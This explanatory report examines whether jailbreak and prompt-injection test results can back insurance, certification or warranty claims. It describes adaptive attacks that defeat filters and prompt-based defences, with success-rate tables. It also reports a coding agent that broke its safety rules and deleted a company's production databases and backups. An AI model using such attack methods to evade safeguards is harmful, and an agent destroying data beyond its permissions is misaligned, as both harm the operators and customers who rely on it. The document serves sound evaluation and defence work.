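# Can a point-in-time jailbreak test support an insurance or certification claim?

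## What a jailbreak test shows and what a certificate or policy promises

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, learn from text that contains a good deal of dangerous knowledge, and most developers add safeguards to try to stop users from drawing on it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as helping to break into a computer network or make a weapon. In a jailbreak test, people attack a system and record how often they succeed. Developers run these tests to find weak points. Insurers, certifiers and corporate buyers would also like to use the results as evidence that a system is safe enough to cover, approve or buy.

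A jailbreak test covers one version of one system, over a few days or weeks, against the attacks the testers chose. But an insurance policy usually runs for a year, and attackers can try something new at any point during that time.

Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the system reads as part of its job, and the system follows them against the interest of the person or firm it serves. The difference matters for insurance because the two attacks tend to hurt different people. When a user jailbreaks a public chatbot to get help with a weapon, the danger falls on strangers, and the operator may lose no money or data. A firm and its customers bear the loss if a hidden instruction makes the firm's assistant send out customer records.

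Safeguards come in layers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical developer. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A classifier (a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) screens each request, and another screens each answer before the user sees it. Repeated suspicious requests lead to suspension, then a ban, and in the worst cases a report to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to open new accounts. The developer also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to resist them. A test result applies only to the layers that were on during the test, so querying the bare model gives researchers no information about the filters. Daily updates also mean that researchers who attack the full service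 are testing a slightly different system each day.

### How testers run a jailbreak test

A jailbreak test begins with a list of harmful requests. In the procedure of Clymer and colleagues, experts on the threat write requests that represent the help a real attacker would need. Testers can then pay a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards with any input they like, or automate the attacks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI built a toolkit to recombine parts of known jailbreaks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, reusable techniques that in this study had to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found them for two of the models at an estimated cost to the attacker of under $300. It found none for the other two, but said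 this was "not a certificate of safety", only a sign that the models had resisted the attacks it ran.

Someone then has to grade the answers, and the measured success rate can depend heavily on the method. Early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. That method costs little to run and is reproducible, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker. Many later graders are AI models trained or instructed to judge whether the answer fulfils the request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 50 requests and three small open models. One of the attacks tested translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Phrase-matching counted it as successful in 96.0% of the 150 combinations of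 request and model, while a grading model that checked for specific and convincing answers counted 2.7%. When the researchers read the final answers from one of the three models, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of individual attempts that work or the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt works. Only the second rises as the attacker makes more attempts. If every attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when *p* is 1%, 90 attempts give the attacker about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

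### Certificate, warranty and policy

NIST's *Certification*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines certification as a procedure by which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specific requirements. What a certificate shows therefore depends on the requirement, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies, defines very loosely as a "need or expectation that is stated". A requirement could be that no attack from a given list succeeds. It could also be that the company tests its system every quarter, which the company can do even if its testers keep jailbreaking the system. A certificate does not promise payment, and the IEC vocabulary notes that the assurance does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. The assurance also concerns conformity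 that has already been demonstrated. Under the heading "What about assurances next week?", NIST training slides treat later checks, known as surveillance, as a separate task.

A warranty is a seller's promise about what a product is or how it will perform, and a seller who breaks it can owe the buyer a remedy. Sellers can give one without meaning to. Minnesota Statutes' *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* reproduces a section of the commercial code that most US states share. Under that section, any statement of fact about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain creates a warranty, even without formal words. The rule covers goods, and a lawyer would need to determine whether it also covers an AI service delivered online. Still, a vendor who puts "resists all known jailbreaks" in a sales document should expect a disappointed customer to treat the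 phrase as a promise.

In an insurance policy, the insurer promises to pay for defined losses, up to a limit, in a stated period. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give the usual period as one year. (Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, which is a conflict of interest when the paper recommends more of it.) They distinguish first-party cover, for damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or business, from liability cover, for claims that other people bring against the policyholder. Armilla, which also sells AI insurance, illustrates liability cover with a retailer whose chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer does not offer. Customers bring a class action, and the insurer pays the settlement and agreed defence costs, up to the limit and minus a deductible, which the retailer pays.

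An insurer promises nothing about how the chatbot will behave. It can sensibly cover a system it knows attackers can jailbreak, provided the losses are small enough and the premium is high enough. An insurance policy is therefore rather weak evidence that a system is secure.

### The steps from test to promise

Getting from a test result to any of these promises takes several inferences, and each can fail while the others hold.

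Clymer and colleagues set out the assumptions needed to apply test results to a deployed system in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It assumes that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in service, that the model behaves in the test as it does with real users, and that the developer keeps the safeguards in place afterwards. A buyer who builds a product on someone else's model must also account for differences between the tested model and that product. Trout and colleagues observe that two products built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their filters, their instructions and the documents they can access.

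To generalize from the attacks tried to future attacks, the safety case relies on two claims: that the requests tested represent what misusers will ask for, and that the red team's members are on average more competent than the individual attackers of concern, with comparable resources and good incentives. Clymer and colleagues can make the second claim because they consider only novice attackers with less than $30,000. That claim is much harder to defend for skilled attackers. FAR.AI likewise assumes a low-effort attacker in its headline costs, and for some models expert attention increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

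*From the test date to the policy period.* The safety case covers the next month, which it describes as an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer needs to notice and correct rising risk. It also assumes that the red team keeps working throughout that month. An insurer who relies on a single test is committed for about a year and usually cannot patch the system.

*From a successful jailbreak to a financial loss.* Trout and colleagues compute expected loss as severity × probability × usage. They would use red teaming to find out how bad a failure can get, and performance evaluations (tests under ordinary working conditions) to estimate how often failures occur. This seems reasonable for mistakes but is incomplete for deliberate attacks, because neither kind of test measures how many attackers there will be. Loss records do not yet provide that information either. *When Agent Automation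 Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses past cyber, software and AI incidents to set the size of simulated losses, but does not treat any of them as direct evidence of how often AI agents will lead to claims.

The possible losses also depend on where an agent is used. Trout and colleagues contrast a certified agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. The two might have identical models and safeguards but very different possible losses. Coverage also depends on the policy's wording. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that whether a cyber policy covers a prompt injection depends on whether the attack counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". Insurers spent years defining what constitutes a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026),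 and AI agents are now raising new questions.

### One clean result, written three ways

Suppose a vendor of a customer-service assistant reports that none of 5,000 attacks succeeded. As a record of the test, a usable version might read:

> From 2 to 13 March our staff made 5,000 attempts to jailbreak version 4.1 of the assistant, with its input and output filters on. They tried each of 50 published techniques once on each of 100 harmful requests. Our grading model classified no answer as fulfilling a request.

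Each added detail changes what the zero means. Five thousand attempts could also have been one technique on 5,000 requests, which would be much weaker evidence about techniques. "Once each" matters because models answer with some randomness. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a small Llama 2 model gave no harmful answer to 50 requests made without a jailbreak. When they made each request 100 times, their stricter grader found at least one success on half of them. The grader matters too. For an attack that wraps requests in nested fiction, one classifier in the same study reported no successes where another grader counted 56 in 150. "Our staff" also matters, because ISO/IEC classes such work as first-party assessment, and would do so even if the vendor had brought in outside consultants under its control.

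Anyone with the logs can check this version. In ISO/IEC's terms it is open to verification, which concerns results already obtained. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, would call it a descriptive claim. The forecast is an inferential one, since it generalises beyond the attacks in the test:

> Over the next twelve months, no more than one in 10,000 attempts to jailbreak the assistant will succeed.

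The figure of one in 10,000 depends on which attempts are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates something definite only once the testers have specified what counts as success, the range of harmful goals, and the attacker's conditions and resources. To support the forecast, the vendor would have to specify all of this, give some reason to think that 50 published techniques resemble next winter's attacks, allow for successes the grader missed, and commit to retesting when the assistant changes. Even then, the forecast could be only plausible, which is the standard ISO/IEC sets for validating claims about future use.

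The statement about insured losses needs inputs that no jailbreak test produces:

> Jailbreaks of the assistant will cost the insurer about $30,000 in the policy year.

An example calculation of such a figure assumes 200,000 hostile attempts in the year, a claim from one in ten successful attacks, a loss of $40,000 per claim and a deductible of $25,000 per claim. These numbers are all invented. The table shows the results for two possible success rates per attempt, treating attempts as independent.

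| | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean test of 5,000 attempts | 61% | 95% |
| Expected successful attacks in the year | 20 | 2 |
| Expected claims | 2 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss before the deductible | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected cost to the insurer | $30,000 | $3,000 |

The vendor's test informs only the success rate in the calculation. A clean result gives little indication of which of the two columns applies, although the insurer's cost differs tenfold between them. The other inputs have to come from usage records, claims experience and the policy itself. Because the inputs are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the result proportionally, so an insurer with an excellent test but a poor guess at the number of attacks still has a poor estimate of its cost.

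### Harm that never becomes a claim

Insured losses are also only part of the harm that jailbreak testers look for. If someone uses a jailbroken model to help plan an attack, the victims may never learn that a model was involved, or may be unable to prove it, and the firm that ran the model may never face a claim. Rosanes (September 2026) reported in *Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed* that the developer Moonshot AI had stayed silent for six weeks after a warning about a jailbreak. Such an event is a safety failure even if no policyholder suffers a loss, and Rosanes notes that the questions it raises are still unresolved in cyber and professional liability wordings.

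The most severe harms may be too large for insurance to absorb. Trout and colleagues class a widespread bioterrorist attack among the risks that conventional private markets can hardly insure, because the losses would be so large and so many would arrive together. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses. A policy with a modest limit can look profitable every year while the public carries nearly all of the catastrophic risk.

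An AI system can also cause a loss without being jailbroken. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that the agent broke its safety rules using an access token with too many permissions, and that no attack was involved. A perfect score on a jailbreak test would not have helped PocketOS's insurer predict that loss. A test's value to an insurer therefore depends largely on which harmful requests the testers choose. Requests about weapons provide evidence of danger to the public, but an underwriter covering a retailer's chatbot would learn more from attempts to extract customer records or obtain unauthorised refunds.

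## Choosing the attacks: fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Once testers have a list of harmful requests, they choose the attacks. In a static test, they send the same preset attacks however the system responds. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. The two approaches can give opposite results for the same system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried a standard prompt injection on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and it never worked. When a program revised the injection after each failure, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

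Developers can train a model to refuse published attacks or write a filter that recognises them. A static test built from the same attacks then mostly measures how well the developer has blocked them, while real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to published attacks.

Even among fixed attacks, the choice of attack changes the measured rate of unsafe answers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran known attacks on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and small changes of wording each did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. A tester who used only encoding tricks would have reported less than half the rate found with role-play and template attacks.

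The attacker's budget can also affect the result. On the small open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that keeps rewording the request beat one based on nested fiction by 32 percentage points. But the rewording attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, and the fiction attack only one. When the researchers allowed each attack five answers per request and cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points.

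### Earlier defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers ran into this problem earlier with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A slight change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many teams published defences after testing them against the attacks then in use. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered pictures. A year later Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why many defences had seemed to work. The usual attacks follow a gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the picture affects the classifier's answer. Some defences had only made the gradient useless, which stopped the usual attacks but left the classifier's weaknesses in place. Attacks that worked around this succeeded.

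In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. The developers of these defences had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves, but their attacks were too weak to find the flaws. A test report that describes an attack as adaptive therefore still needs to show that the attack was strong enough to find flaws.

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago. Many papers reuse a fixed set of old prompts, or run a general-purpose attack program with little computation and without adjusting it to the defence. The problem is partly technical, because a program can adjust a picture by tiny amounts but has to swap whole words or pieces of words in a text, where small changes can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise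 a string of 20 word-pieces. Skilled people working by trial and error often do better.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, took 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. They attacked each one with the methods they thought most likely to work, drawn from four families:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. The researchers found these unreliable and used them on only one defence.
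- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model proposes an input, receives a score for the result, and learns from many such rounds.
- In a search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and the program keeps the best of the new ones.
- In human red-teaming, people write and revise the attacks themselves.

Two of the defences try to stop prompt injection only by changing the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office tasks using data that may contain injected instructions. They report attack success rates as low as 1% for the benchmark's static attacks and above 95% for their own search attack.

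The detailed results vary more than that summary suggests. Each cell below gives the success rate of AgentDojo's standard injection, followed by that of the search attack. MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defences, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MetaSecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 0% → 75% |
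| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 4% → 99% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 6% → 94% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 4% → 95% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 4% → 82% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 71% |

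The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to a model already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even in the static test. The GPT-5 Mini column is perhaps the most useful for someone reading a vendor's report. Its static results are all zero, with or without a defence, so they don't show which defences help. The search attack's success rate in that column ranges from 47% to 81%.

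Results on the jailbreak defences were similar. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% on both released Circuit Breakers models after making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026). Nasr and colleagues report success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences, although rates near zero were originally reported for the majority.

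Attackers who did not know a defence's design were only modestly less successful than those who did. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

For the human attacks, the researchers ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them might attempt a scenario that the program attacked in a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

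Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, at most 2.4% succeeded on any model with the defence on. A vendor could truthfully publish that figure as an attack success rate, and a reader might well consider it a strong result.

The study has limits that matter for insurance. The researchers followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so their results cannot be used to rank the defences. They also gave the attacker generous computing resources, to test whether a defence could be broken rather than how hard it was to break. Attacks on filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. An underwriter worried mainly about casual attackers needs to know the difficulty as well. Still, the successful attacks did not need many queries. For the combinations in the table, the median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110.

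Nasr and colleagues also left out one promising group of defences. In systems such as CaMeL, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted data, so an injection cannot change which steps it takes. The attack would have been bound to fail against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers point out that such defences suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. Even so, their results do not show that an adaptive attacker can defeat every defence.

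### Defences tested since

Later work has largely adopted the study's method. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven existing defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences with the best static results, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. That rate is high, but well below most of those in the table above. The models differ, so the gap can't be attributed to attack quality alone, but it suggests that "tested adaptively" is not a single standard.

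Some defences have held up better against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new injections and restores attack success against most defences that had stopped the static attack. But success rates against DRIFT, a system-level defence, more than doubled but stayed low, rising from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive program made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That result is encouraging for a firm that can specify in advance what must not leave the system, such as a password. A similar check for dangerous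 advice is much harder to write because such advice can take many forms.

A guard can also stop some kinds of attack much better than others. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes SkillSonar, a guard for agents that load add-on skills, and reruns the attack procedure against the finished guard. The guard cut the success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks on what the paper calls specification integrity. The attackers had only three rounds of refinement, so attackers with more rounds might do better. An insurer covering data breaches would want the privacy figure reported separately.

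Defences that restrict an agent from outside the model have had less adaptive testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most of the headline results for these defences, including those for CaMeL and Progent, come from static benchmarks. Some designers have attacked their own systems, but nobody has applied a standard, independent adaptive test across these defences.

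A failed adaptive attack does not always show that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence against prompt injection with a published attack program. The program's reward stayed at zero in most configurations, which gave it no information about which attempts were better. The paper says that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against static attacks. A less careful vendor could have reported the same run as a 0% success rate under adaptive attack. A sensible check is to run the program on the same system with the defence off. If the attack fails there too, its failure is little evidence that the defence works.

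### Why fixed tests saturate

A benchmark is saturated when most systems score near the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Public attacks make saturation more likely because developers patch the weaknesses they expose and add their prompts to training data. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can also optimise against a public grader, which raises scores without making the system more robust. They cite an earlier study, BenchRisk, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no useful life.

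*JailMeter* (2026) reapplied 11 published attack methods to 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on the newer models, which it attributes to better safety training. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that four older attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of 50 requests, while a newer attack sometimes did. *JailMeter* also found that some smaller models resisted attacks only because they could not follow the complicated instructions. A vendor who replaced such a model with a more capable one could make the product easier to jailbreak.

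*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of saturation. Its platform runs three jailbreak tests. Jailbroken and Cipher apply fixed techniques, while in PAIR an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompts. Higher scores mean the tested model resisted more attacks.

| Model tested | Jailbroken (fixed) | Cipher (fixed) | PAIR (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
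| GPT-5 Mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview differ by less than five points on Jailbroken but by 76 on PAIR. The platform averages the three tests, so GPT-5 Mini gets 90.2 for jailbreak robustness, and an insurer who sees only that average cannot tell that a quarter of the adaptive attacks worked.

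*aiXamine* lists three of these models in its main tables as "Claude-4.5", "GPT-5" and "Gemini 3", and only an appendix shows that the team used the smaller Haiku, Mini and Flash versions. Someone who relied on the labels could easily apply the scores to the wrong model. The team last tested these three models in November and December 2025, but the paper didn't appear until August 2026.

All five Qwen3.5 models in the paper's jailbreak table scored between 97 and 99 on PAIR, including one with only 4 billion parameters. They may be unusually robust, but the scores could also reflect training against PAIR, which has been public since 2023. Developers can train against a published attack program much as they can against a list of prompts. Qwen3.5-27B was also very cautious, answering only 43% of a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, compared with 91% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.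 Testing it with a human attacker or a different program would help show how well it resists attacks other than PAIR.

### Benchmarks that still separate systems in late 2026

The requests in older public benchmarks have stayed useful longer than the attacks. Nasr and colleagues got informative results by using new attacks with AgentDojo's tasks and the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which recombines known jailbreaks, still showed differences between leading models in 2026.

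Testers can keep a static suite current by adding attacks as researchers publish them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses coding agents to turn papers into runnable attacks, and repairs a reproduced attack again if it performs substantially worse than expected. The extra repair is useful because a faulty copy of an attack makes every system look safer than it is.

Another approach is to keep the attacks secret, as the MLCommons benchmark released in October 2026 does. Models are still far from a perfect score on it. Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The rate on plain requests was a poor guide to the rate under attack. For violent crime it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

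The benchmark results suggest that the effect of attacks depends on model size. Three smaller models gave unsafe answers about 21 percentage points more often under attack than on plain requests, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave them less often. Maple and colleagues suggest that these larger models may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it, that they may fail to understand the altered request, or that the grader may misread the answer. If the models do recognise familiar forms, an attacker with an unfamiliar one could still succeed.

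An underwriter should not treat the benchmark's percentages as precise. On a set of answers labelled by people, the automated grader passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates cannot apply to the whole benchmark, because a grader that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, about twice what it reported. This makes the true unsafe rates hard to recover. The benchmark is more informative than an exhausted public list, but it is still a static test that sends one message per attack and does not adapt to refusals. It also covers neither agents nor proprietary models.

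### What each method costs and can support

Static suites are quick to run. The *aiXamine* team typically needed one or two days to run all 46 of its tests on one model, and most of those tests have nothing to do with jailbreaks. A good result supports the claim that a particular version resisted particular attacks. It is also some evidence that the system can resist customers who copy old jailbreaks from the web, since Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. Even a saturated suite remains useful to the developer, because an old attack that starts working again after an update is a sign that something has broken. But a static suite cannot show how well the system will resist someone who changes the attack.

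Automated adaptive attacks need more queries and skill than static tests. If the customer-service vendor from the earlier example allowed 800 queries for each of its 100 harmful requests, it would make up to 80,000 queries, sixteen times as many as in its static test. It could probably stop much sooner, as the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Someone also has to fit the scoring to the defence and read the apparent successes, because attack programs sometimes score highly without achieving the harmful goal. A clean result supports the claim that a named program, with stated access and a stated budget, found no working attack. The program may still miss attacks that people would find, as the search attack did in 31% of the scenarios it shared with the competition.

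The competition's prizes averaged $500 per challenge, not counting the cost of building the platform, running the models and judging disputed entries. Hiring a few experts may be cheaper, but the range of results among the three people who attempted every scenario suggests that a small team's findings depend heavily on who is in it. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about the defences, so that the test does not depend on secrecy. If capable people with that information and enough time find nothing, the vendor can make a considerably stronger claim than it could from either automated method alone. It should state how many people took part, what they knew and how long they spent, because "experts could not break it" could describe two consultants working for an afternoon or 500 people competing for prizes.

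## How to read a low success rate or a cost to jailbreak

An underwriter or buyer usually sees the result of a jailbreak test as one number, either a success rate (often zero) or the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak. They rarely see the thousands of attempts behind that number.

### Zero successes in 5,000 attempts

In the earlier example, a vendor made 5,000 attempts to jailbreak its customer-service assistant, and none succeeded. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If each attempt works independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

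(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 5,000 attempts it gives 0.06% per attempt, or about one success in 1,670.

Even a 0.06% success rate may be too high, because an attacker can make many attempts. At that rate, the chance that 5,000 similar attempts all fail is about 5%, and the chance that 10,000 all fail is about 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). The chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is therefore about 99.75%. The true rate may well be lower, or even zero, but the vendor's test cannot rule out 0.06% at the usual standard of evidence.

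| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 10,000 attempts at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 99.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10% |

The vendor forecast a success rate of no more than one in 10,000 (0.01%), and would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes to support that. In the invented loss calculation accompanying the forecast, a rate of 0.06% means 120 successful attacks in the year and costs the insurer $180,000, compared with $30,000 at a rate of 0.01%.

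One success in 5,000 attempts raises the upper bound on the success rate from 0.06% to about 0.095%. A vendor who reports one success is therefore in nearly the same statistical position as a vendor who reports none, and it would be a mistake to treat only the second as safe.

Dependence between attempts matters more. The vendor tried 50 techniques on 100 requests each, and a technique that fails on one request will often fail on the other 99 for the same reason. For estimating how likely another technique is to work, the sample size is therefore 50, and the upper bound is about 6%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker with 50 more techniques of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding with at least one.

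Similar arithmetic helps with low rates above zero. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would more likely than not succeed within 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second.

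### Why the bound fails for an adaptive attacker

The rule of three assumes that future attempts are random draws from the same pool the testers sampled. This is reasonable for many customers pasting in old jailbreaks of the kinds tested. But an adaptive attacker learns from each refusal and soon sends prompts that the testers' procedure would almost never have produced. The test puts no upper limit on how often those prompts work. For example, GPT-5 Mini's attack success rate rose from 0% to 75% under adaptive injections.

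Suppose an assistant has a weakness that only one in a billion randomly assembled prompts would hit. Five thousand random attempts will almost certainly miss it, and so will five million. Someone who can tell from the refusals that they are getting closer might find it in an afternoon. If the weakness is a universal jailbreak, their success rate then jumps from nearly zero to nearly 100%, as does that of anyone they share it with. More random attempts tighten the bound on a random attacker's success rate but give little information about an attacker who learns from refusals.

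### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Even for attackers who don't adapt, an average success rate doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. The earlier calculation, in which 90 attempts per request at a 1% success rate break about 60% of requests, assumes that every request carries the same risk. If one request in 100 always works and the others never do, 90 attempts per request will break only 1% of requests.

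*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own probability of a successful jailbreak per attempt. It models how these probabilities vary across requests with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the distribution to a small number of attempts per request, then estimate the share of requests for which at least one of a larger number of attempts, *N*, would succeed. That share is 1 − B(α, β + *N*)/B(α, β), where α and β are the fitted parameters and B is the beta function.

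Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast the most dangerous prompt among many more prompts than they tested. A model that refuses a prompt once may still answer it one time in 10,000. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, *p*. The method has four steps:

1. Measure *p* for each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
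2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a roughly straight line in the tail for many distributions.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts expected in use. The forecast score is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability.

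The straight line means that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts works one time in 10^6, and the riskiest of 1,000 works one time in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will work about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60. Testers could therefore forecast these higher success rates before seeing any harmful answers.

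Jones and colleagues tried this with prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, on two Claude models and their base versions. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too high are safer for an insurer than ones that are too low. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both the 72% accuracy figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

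Most of these experiments also used the model's internal word probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce a particular harmful text. A tester without access to those probabilities has to sample each prompt many times, which is expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each prompt, and uses the estimates to forecast the risk from unseen prompts. The forecasts were reliable when the researchers split 7,725 prompts into 30% for testing and 70% to stand in for deployment. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set. The prompts were also less varied than their number suggests, because they consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals.

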